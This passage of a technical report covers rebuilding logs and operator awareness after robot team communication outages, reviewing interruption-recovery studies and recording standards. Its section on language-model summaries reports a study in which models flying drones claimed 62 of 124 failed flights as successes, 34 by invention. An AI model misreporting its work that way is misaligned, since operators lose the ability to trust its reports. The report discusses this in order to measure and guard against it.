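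Merging logs can't recover an event that nobody sensed or whose record was lost. If a branch drifted into the channel behind B and no camera or sonar was pointing that way, the merged log won't show it. If B sinks before anyone collects its records, A has the message that B sent but not B's record of entering the channel. The logs also can't show why "hold" went missing. A bridge blocking the signal, a jammer or a broken receiver on B would each leave a record that the order was sent and no record that it was received.

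### The Aquaticus datasets

Novitzky and colleagues released recordings of their capture-the-flag games from the summer of 2018 so that researchers without robot boats could study them. The recordings include the vehicles' tracks, the state of the game, speech between people and between people and robots, and video of the participants. In one paper, they mention both 13 games and six full games, so the other seven were probably partial games or games with one player on each side. At least one game, played on August 10, 2018, in an area of 160 by 80 meters, can be downloaded from the project's website.

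An analyst could use these recordings to investigate a failure like that of the tagged robot that obeyed an order to defend. The game data would give the time of the tag. The tracks would show the robot heading home, turning back and circling its flag, and the speech would show that "defend" came after the tag and before the robot turned back.

Finding out what the operator knew is harder. The audio could show whether the operator was talking when the game announced the tag. If the operator later asked why the robot wasn't tagging anyone, that would be good evidence that they had missed the announcement. If they said nothing, the recording wouldn't show whether they had heard it.

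A single computer decides every tag, which makes the analysis easier. It checks that the two vehicles are within 10 meters of each other, that both are on the tagger's side and that the tagger is not tagged. Its log is therefore enough to put all the tags in order, but it can't show when each player heard about them.

Some communication takes place outside the game's computers, so their recordings may lack anything that players said to referees and safety staff over the handheld radio. If a kayaker suddenly turned for the dock because of a referee's call, the recordings might show the turn but not the reason for it. MIT also told participants to wave their hands as a general distress call, which only a camera would record.

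Novitzky and colleagues' data could be useful for testing a reconstruction method, although they didn't collect it to study outages. A researcher could delete one boat's messages for four minutes, merge what is left and check the result against the full recording. The researcher would probably have to rely on timestamps, since the published descriptions of the data don't mention vector clocks. The kayaks carried GPS receivers, so their clocks may have agreed well enough to put the messages in order.

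### Recording tools and standards

Many robot teams already have a recorder. ROS 2 includes rosbag2, a tool that saves the messages that pass between parts of a robot's software. It records only messages that reach it, so a recorder on the operator's computer gets nothing from a boat once the link fails, and each robot needs its own recorder. Van der Meer and colleagues found a similar weakness in the older version of ROS. Their rovers could not connect to a coordinating program on the ground station when the network had a delay, so they gave each rover its own coordinating program.

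By default, rosbag2 now saves to a file format called MCAP, which has fields for the time the sender published each message, the time the recorder saved it and an optional sequence number. The two times are close to event time and receipt time. But if the recorder doesn't know when the sender published a message, it must enter the saving time in both fields, so an hour-old report that arrives after an outage can look new. MCAP has no standard field for the counts of a vector clock, so a team has to put those in its own messages.

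Transport has stricter rules. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically, requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over and when it begins an emergency maneuver. Timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second, but the data must still show the order of events that share the same timestamp. The regulation also requires protection against tampering.

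Large ships carry voyage data recorders, which save position, speed and heading along with radio traffic and conversation on the bridge. International standards call for 48 hours of data in protected capsules and 30 days in separate storage. Airliners have separate recorders for flight data and cockpit sound. A 2024 US law extends cockpit sound recording from two hours to 25, because older recorders often overwrote the audio of an incident before anyone could save it.

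Each of these standards covers a single vehicle, so investigators have to combine the records of two vehicles themselves. Researchers have proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, but rescue robots and small drones seem to have no binding standard of this kind, and mixed teams have even less guidance. A team can borrow the useful parts of the vehicle standards, such as a fixed list of events to record, a minimum storage time and a recorder that survives the loss of the vehicle.

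### Tampering and the privacy of speech

Copies in several logs make tampering harder. Suppose someone tries to blame B by adding a record to its log that "hold" arrived at 10:02:10. B's later records should then show a count of at least 1 for the operator. But A has a copy of B's message with the counts [0, 0, 2], so the forger would also have to change A's log, and perhaps the operator's.

A team can also chain its records by including in each one a hash of the record before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents, so if someone edits record 41, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 42. A forger with full control of the robot could recalculate every later hash, so the robot should send its latest hash to its teammates with each message.

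Neither measure shows who wrote a record. Burleigh and colleagues warn that the Bundle Protocol doesn't guarantee a sender's identity, and that the receiver has to check a digital signature. A signature shows which robot's key signed the record, but not that the record is true, because a robot with a faulty depth sensor will also sign wrong depths.

Speech is probably the most sensitive part of the log. A voice can identify the speaker, and European data protection law treats a recording of an identifiable person as personal data. A rescue robot's microphone may also record casualties and bystanders who never agreed to be recorded. Team members may talk less if they know their employer can replay every word, which is a problem in a team that depends on talking.

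Keeping only transcripts would expose less, but when a transcript contains an incorrect command, only the audio can show whether the speaker or the software made the mistake. A sensible compromise is to restrict access to the audio more tightly than to the rest of the log, and to delete it after a set period unless there has been an incident.

US law bars accident investigators from releasing cockpit recordings to the public, although they can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. WHOI lets teams password-protect an online Alvin dive log for up to two years, perhaps more to give scientists first use of their data than to protect anyone's privacy. Aquaticus published its speech and video, which is reasonable for a game with recruited participants, but a team that records a real rescue would need a much better reason to do the same.

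## Rebuilding the operator's picture after a breakdown

Merging the logs restores the record, but the operator still has to understand it while the vehicles keep moving. Most of the evidence on how people do this comes from interruption studies, in which someone leaves a display for a minute or two and returns to a changed situation.

### Why people miss what has changed

People usually notice a change because something moves or flickers. In laboratory studies of change blindness, participants look at two pictures of a scene that differ in one prominent object, with a brief blank screen in between. The blank screen hides the flicker, which makes the difference surprisingly hard to find.

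Without the flicker, people have to compare what they see with what they remember. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, point out that these memories are sparse because people take in only the details they need at the time. On a map, people also have to work out which icon is which. If eight identical icons have all moved, remembering that one was at the north gate doesn't tell an operator where that vehicle is now. People also tend to overrate their ability to notice changes, so they may not see that they need help.

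An operator who watches the screen throughout an outage probably has the same problem. The icons stand still while the link is down and all jump at once when it returns, so the operator can easily miss the jump that matters.

People also take time to restart a task after an interruption, a delay psychologists call the resumption lag. In *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, Labonté and Vachon (2021) had 110 people follow five red dots among seven black ones as all of them drifted across a screen. On some trials, arithmetic problems covered the dots for 5, 15 or 30 seconds while the dots kept moving underneath. Then all the dots turned black, and people had to pick out the five targets. The longer the interruption, the slower people were to start and the more mistakes they made. After 30 seconds, in which a dot could drift almost a third of the way across the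 display, they found 2.5 targets on average, compared with the 2.1 expected from guessing.

People with better working memory were more accurate after interruptions of any length. People who were good at visual search resumed faster after interruptions of 15 or 30 seconds. This suggests that people rely on memory after a short interruption, but also have to search the scene again after a longer one.

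### A change table against instant replay

*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared five tools for helping people catch up after an interruption. The 35 participants, about seven per tool, watched a simulated airspace around a ship, with about 50 aircraft on the map at any time. They had to report each significant change and say what it was. About half of the changes were aircraft crossing a range ring toward the ship, which were easy to infer from the aircraft's position. The others included new aircraft, sudden drops in altitude and turns toward the ship.

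Each participant completed three 15-minute scenarios, with about 36 changes in each. The screen went blank without warning five times per scenario, three times for 30 seconds and twice for 120 seconds, while the aircraft carried on. One or two changes happened in each short gap and five or six in each long one.

| Tool | What it added to the map | Changes that happened during a gap, and errors |
|---|---|---|
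| No aid | Nothing | 23 seconds on average to report one |
| Basic replay | A replay from the start of the last gap, at 20 times normal speed | 32 seconds, and people reported only half of them |
| Explicit replay | The same replay, with a red triangle and a "pop" at each change | Fewer misses overall than basic replay or no aid |
| Explicit markers | Red triangles that stayed until the person reported the change | Few misses overall, but the most wrong reports |
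| CHEX | A table of changes, each linked to its aircraft on the map | 10 seconds, no misses and the fewest wrong reports |

CHEX ("Change History EXplicit") is a table of changes. Each row gives a time, an aircraft and a short description, and selecting a row circles the aircraft on the map. Across all changes, including those that happened while people were watching, CHEX users responded 57% faster than people with no aid. The red triangles showed which aircraft had changed but not how, so people often guessed.

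Basic replay left people to spot the changes by eye. A two-minute gap took six seconds to replay, with five or six changes going by while the live situation moved on. When St. John and colleagues separated ring crossings from the harder changes, people were slower with basic replay than with any other tool or no aid at all, and the differences between tools were largest for the harder changes. People still pressed the replay button an average of 31 times in the first scenario, 34 in the second and 31 in the third, or about six times per gap. They may have kept using it because watching events unfold feels informative.

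The response times probably understate the table's advantage, because they cover only the changes people reported, and people with no aid missed many of the hardest ones. But the task suited the table unusually well. The table listed every change that mattered and no others, so a participant could do most of the job by working down the rows. The researchers were also testing their own invention. An effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but a real table would sometimes list trivial changes and leave out important ones.

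St. John and Smallman suggest simple rules, or "trip wires", to decide what goes into the table. They also report that the best place to show a change depends on the task. When monitoring aircraft, people took 29% longer to find critical changes with circles drawn on the map than with a table beside it. For supervising a mission with a team, it was better to show new messages on the map immediately and hide older ones. That arrangement would probably suit an operator who has just regained contact, since their main job is then to catch up.

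### Timelines with bookmarks

In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2006), Scott, Mercier and colleagues criticized the replay tool for not highlighting events or letting people choose which to watch. Explicit replay did mark the changes, but people couldn't skip between them. Their new design was a timeline with a bookmark icon for each event. Selecting a bookmark showed the map as it was at that moment. A second version could also play a chosen stretch at about ten times normal speed.

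Nine students supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes, three with each of the two versions of the timeline and three with no timeline. They were interrupted six times, each time going to another room for about two minutes to find streets on an online map. After half of the interruptions, they faced a simple decision with one workable answer. After the others, they faced a complex decision where the history mattered. For example, a danger area might block a drone's route. Going around either side would avoid it, but the area had been drifting south during the interruption, so the northern detour was better.

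Students with a timeline detected 90% of the events that had happened while they were away, compared with 75% for those without, but the group without a timeline included only three people and 18 interruptions. Recovery time did not differ significantly by aid. The paper reports an improvement in accuracy on simple decisions as significant at a threshold of 0.10, but the p-value is .102, slightly above even that lenient threshold. For complex decisions, where the history should have helped most, there was no sign of greater accuracy (p = .816).

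The students' behavior is more informative than the statistics. Those with a timeline usually read both the bookmarks and the message history before acting, even when the right action was obvious. Several found the timeline cluttered. They relied on the bookmarks for targets and danger areas, but used the bookmarks for changes in drone status mainly to fill in the event report that the experiment required. Scott and colleagues concluded that a timeline should show only events relevant to the mission's goals.

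Later versions gave the timeline to a mission commander overseeing a team of drone operators protecting a convoy. *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* (Wan, Scott and Cummings, 2007) found that the timeline slowed recovery but improved decisions, especially complex ones. *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014), by contrast, reported faster and more accurate recovery. *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)* (Sasangohar, 2009) gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Its 24 participants, half with military training, each worked with and without the timeline. They recovered in 9.8 seconds with it and 28.0 seconds without it, and the timeline improved both their simple and complex decisions.

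Practice doesn't explain the difference. Without the timeline, recovery seems to have taken 31.2 seconds in a first trial and 24.9 in a second, compared with 10.2 and 9.4 with it. (The thesis labels these numbers differently, but only this reading matches its averages.)

The length of the interruption may explain why the two experiments had different results for speed. Wan and colleagues' interruptions lasted one minute, and participants said they had mainly relied on memory. Sasangohar used two-minute interruptions, filled them with a more absorbing task and made the mission harder. A timeline is more useful once people can no longer rely on memory, as the experiment with the dots also suggests.

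Sasangohar then moved the timeline from a separate tablet onto the main map and tested it with 14 people. Most preferred the new position, but it made no significant difference to recovery time overall. It tended to slow people down on simple decisions and help them with complex ones. The new display also had a box for each outside team, which turned red when the link to that team went down and counted how long it had been down. After reconnection, the box showed when the link had last gone down, so the commander could tell how far back to look.

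### When the aid gets in the way

An aid that helps people find changes can still make them worse at the rest of the job. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues tested this with 62 students in a naval simulation (*Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, 2015). The students had to classify each aircraft from five pieces of information, judge how soon the hostile ones would reach the ship, and shoot them down. One group had a change table modeled on CHEX, one had a timeline of when each aircraft would arrive, and one had no aid. In half of the four-minute scenarios, questions about the mission replaced the display for 24 seconds.

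Students with no aid made their first click 2.1 seconds after the interruption, compared with 2.6 seconds for those with the change table and 3.0 seconds for those with the arrival timeline. Students without an aid also returned to their normal decision speed sooner and reported less mental load than those with the change table. They stopped hostile aircraft earlier than students with the arrival timeline, but their advantage over students with the change table was not statistically significant.

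These results count against leaving an aid on the screen all the time, but they are little guide to its value after a serious gap. Hodgetts and colleagues made sure that no aircraft turned hostile during an interruption or in the 20 seconds on either side of it, so that they could measure the effect of losing concentration. The change table therefore contained little urgent information. Students spent only 5% of the 40 seconds after an interruption looking at it, so they had the drawback of a busier screen with almost none of the benefit. The table also listed every change instead of only the significant ones.

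The drawbacks also appeared in uninterrupted scenarios. One sensible response is to open the table only when a link returns or an operator comes back to the display, and to hide it once the operator has dealt with the entries.

### Replay for reviewing a mission

Replay may be more useful after the mission, when nobody is waiting for a decision. Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, had 66 people supervise two simulated ground vehicles on rough terrain. They took over when a vehicle asked for help and corrected its mistakes in identifying objects. Each person then reviewed four moments from the mission in one of three ways:

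- with the Virtual Spectator Interface, a replay that used colors to show hazards and whether each vehicle was driving itself, and also showed the person's own steering and braking
- with an ordinary screen recording
- with a spoken description and no pictures.

In every case an experimenter explained what the person should have done. Everyone then supervised a second mission.

Performance improved after the review, but the review's format made no significant difference. Situation awareness rose by an average of 19% with the new interface, 10% with the recording and 20% with speech alone. According to the paper's abstract, the interface improved awareness more than the other formats did, but the main comparison doesn't support this (p = .64). Among people who started with below-average awareness, the interface group improved by 72% and the recording group by 22%, but that difference was not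 quite significant. Every group had a review, so some or all of the general improvement could have come from practice.

Replay is still worth keeping for review, because a reviewer can pause it, watch one vehicle at a time and ask why something happened, without missing anything new. Someone who has already read the merged log also knows which moments to look at. After an outage, however, the boats keep moving while the operator watches. Replaying a four-minute outage at 20 times speed takes 12 seconds, during which a boat moving at 2 m per second travels another 24 m. With several boats, the operator would probably need to watch the replay more than once.

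### Summaries written by language models

A language model could turn an hour of records into a few sentences, which would be quicker to read than a table. It can fail by leaving out something important or by including something that didn't happen, so a test needs to measure both:

- The omission rate is the share of important events in the log that the summary leaves out.
- The invention rate is the share of statements in the summary that no record supports.

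Suppose a log contains 12 important events and a summary of it contains 10 statements. Nine of the statements each correctly report a different important event, and the other is made up. The summary's omission rate is 3 out of 12, or 25%, and its invention rate is 1 out of 10, or 10%.

The omission rate counts only important events because leaving an action out of a report isn't necessarily a fault. A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of software agents that write code, found that in 5,115 sessions the agents' reports mentioned on average 9.4% of the actions in the log.

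Even a careful summary can lose details that someone needs later. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026), a robot chose the correct room to search first 76 to 77% of the time when its language model had only summaries, and 85% when the model had the history of sightings. A simple rule that used the most recent sightings, with no language model, got 82%, partly because it updated more often. An operator's software should therefore keep the original records available alongside the summary.

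Models can often invent results when they judge their own work. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, had language models fly drones and report the outcome. Of 124 flights that failed, the models reported 62 as successes. In 23 of those 62 cases, the control software had sent a true message that was easy to misread, most often "success" when it had accepted a command but the drone had not yet moved. In five cases the software wrongly reported that the mission was complete, and in the other 34 the model invented the claim. Summaries of another robot's log might have a different error rate, but a model could easily mistake accepted orders in the log for completed ones.

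*LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) describes a language model that identified the sensor fault in all seven drone logs where researchers had planted one. Because these logs all contained faults, they can't show how often the model would report a fault in a healthy flight. Argenziano, Umili and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning*, had a model use a vineyard robot's plan and an updated description of the world to answer questions about what the robot had done, was doing and would do next. A separate planning program had made the plan, because language models often hallucinate when planning.

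*From Robot Execution Traces to Monitoring Graphs* (2026) scores summaries by how similar their meaning is to that of reference descriptions, which gives a single number that doesn't separate omission from invention. None of the figures cited here gives both an omission rate and an invention rate for a summary of several robots' logs, written for an operator who has just regained contact. Until such figures are available, linking every statement to the records behind it is safer. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models for log analysis, favors this approach because a plausible summary with little evidence behind it can mislead readers.

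### When the record is late or incomplete

In the interruption experiments, the computer received every record while the people were away, so CHEX could list every change. After an outage, however, some records may arrive minutes late, and others may never arrive.

A change table can give false reassurance when records are missing. If a robot had six important changes during the outage but only three have reached the operator, even a table that correctly shows every record received will list only three. An operator who has learned to trust the table may stop looking for others. The table needs a row for each known gap, such as "Robot 2: no records since 14:03".

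Late records are also easy to miss in a table sorted by event time. A report from 14:02 that arrives at 14:10 goes below entries the operator has already read. Sorting by receipt time would put it at the top but make an old event look recent. The best option is probably to sort by event time and highlight each row until the operator opens it.

One advantage of an outage over an interruption is that the operator may be free to prepare. They can note what each vehicle was doing, work out where it should be by now and list what to check first. We can learn little from the experiments about how much this would help, because their participants had another task to do.

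### A recovery sequence

The findings suggest an order for presenting information when contact returns. In this example, an operator, Alpha, regains contact at 14:06 with two ground robots and a drone in a mine, after a six-minute outage:

| Step | What Alpha sees or does |
|---|---|
| 1. Immediate dangers | The drone's battery is at 6%, and it is over a flooded shaft |
| 2. Present state and its age | Robot 1 is at junction C, 2 seconds ago. Robot 2 was in the east tunnel, 3 minutes ago |
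| 3. Important changes | At 14:02 Robot 1 found a person. At 14:04 it found the main tunnel blocked |
| 4. Unresolved orders | Robot 2 accepted "search the east tunnel" at 13:59 and has not reported finishing |
| 5. Unknowns | There are no records from Robot 2 after 14:03 |
| 6. Confirmation with the team | Alpha tells Bravo the plan, and Bravo replies that rescuers are already in the east tunnel |

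Dangers come first because people given a history tend to read it before they act, and Alpha should be able to send the drone to safe ground without opening the table. The present state comes before the changes because Alpha has to act on the current situation.

The list of changes should be short, limited to those relevant to the mission's goals, and linked to the map. The merged log gives the sequence of changes. Unresolved orders need a separate step because an order with no outcome doesn't appear as a change. Alpha can then let expired orders lapse and cancel or repeat those still in force.

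Alpha needs the known facts to judge which unknowns matter, so the unknowns come late. But an unknown that is itself a danger belongs in step 1. For example, Robot 2's silence would belong there if Alpha already knew that rescuers were in the east tunnel.

The last step covers what no vehicle recorded. Alpha should state the plan and its main assumptions, and Bravo should correct them or repeat them back. If Alpha only asks "All clear?", Bravo may say yes while having a different picture of the situation.

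The experiments support parts of this sequence but didn't test all of it. The arrangement of the steps is a judgment, and a team whose vehicles stop safely when they lose contact might reasonably start with the unresolved orders.

### How to test recovery

A simulator is the best place to start, because it keeps a full record of what happened while researchers withhold part of it from the operator. They could compare operators' performance with no aid, a change table and the full sequence, testing each with complete, late and partial records.

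Pausing a mission to ask factual questions can measure what the operator knows. Dallas and colleagues stopped each mission five times and asked three questions about each of the two vehicles: what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next. This gave a score out of 30. After an outage, the right answer to some questions should be "unknown", so that a confident guess counts as an error. The questions may teach people what to look for, so it would be wise to run some missions without pauses.

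Time to the first correct action measures how soon the operator can do something useful. The first click is a poor substitute, since an operator can click quickly on the wrong vehicle. Researchers need to decide beforehand which actions count as correct and how long to wait for one. Sasangohar recorded no action if the operator did nothing for 50 seconds.

Researchers also need a time limit for counting a change as missed. St. John and colleagues counted a change as missed if nobody reported it within three minutes or by the end of the scenario. Researchers should report misses alongside response times, because an aid that reveals only the easy changes can have a fast average response time. They should also count wrong reports, or people could score well by guessing.

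The experiment also has to be large enough. Researchers would need roughly 100 independent observations in each group to distinguish reliably between detection rates of 90% and 75%, the rates in the study with nine students. They would need more if they observed the same person several times, because those observations are not fully independent.
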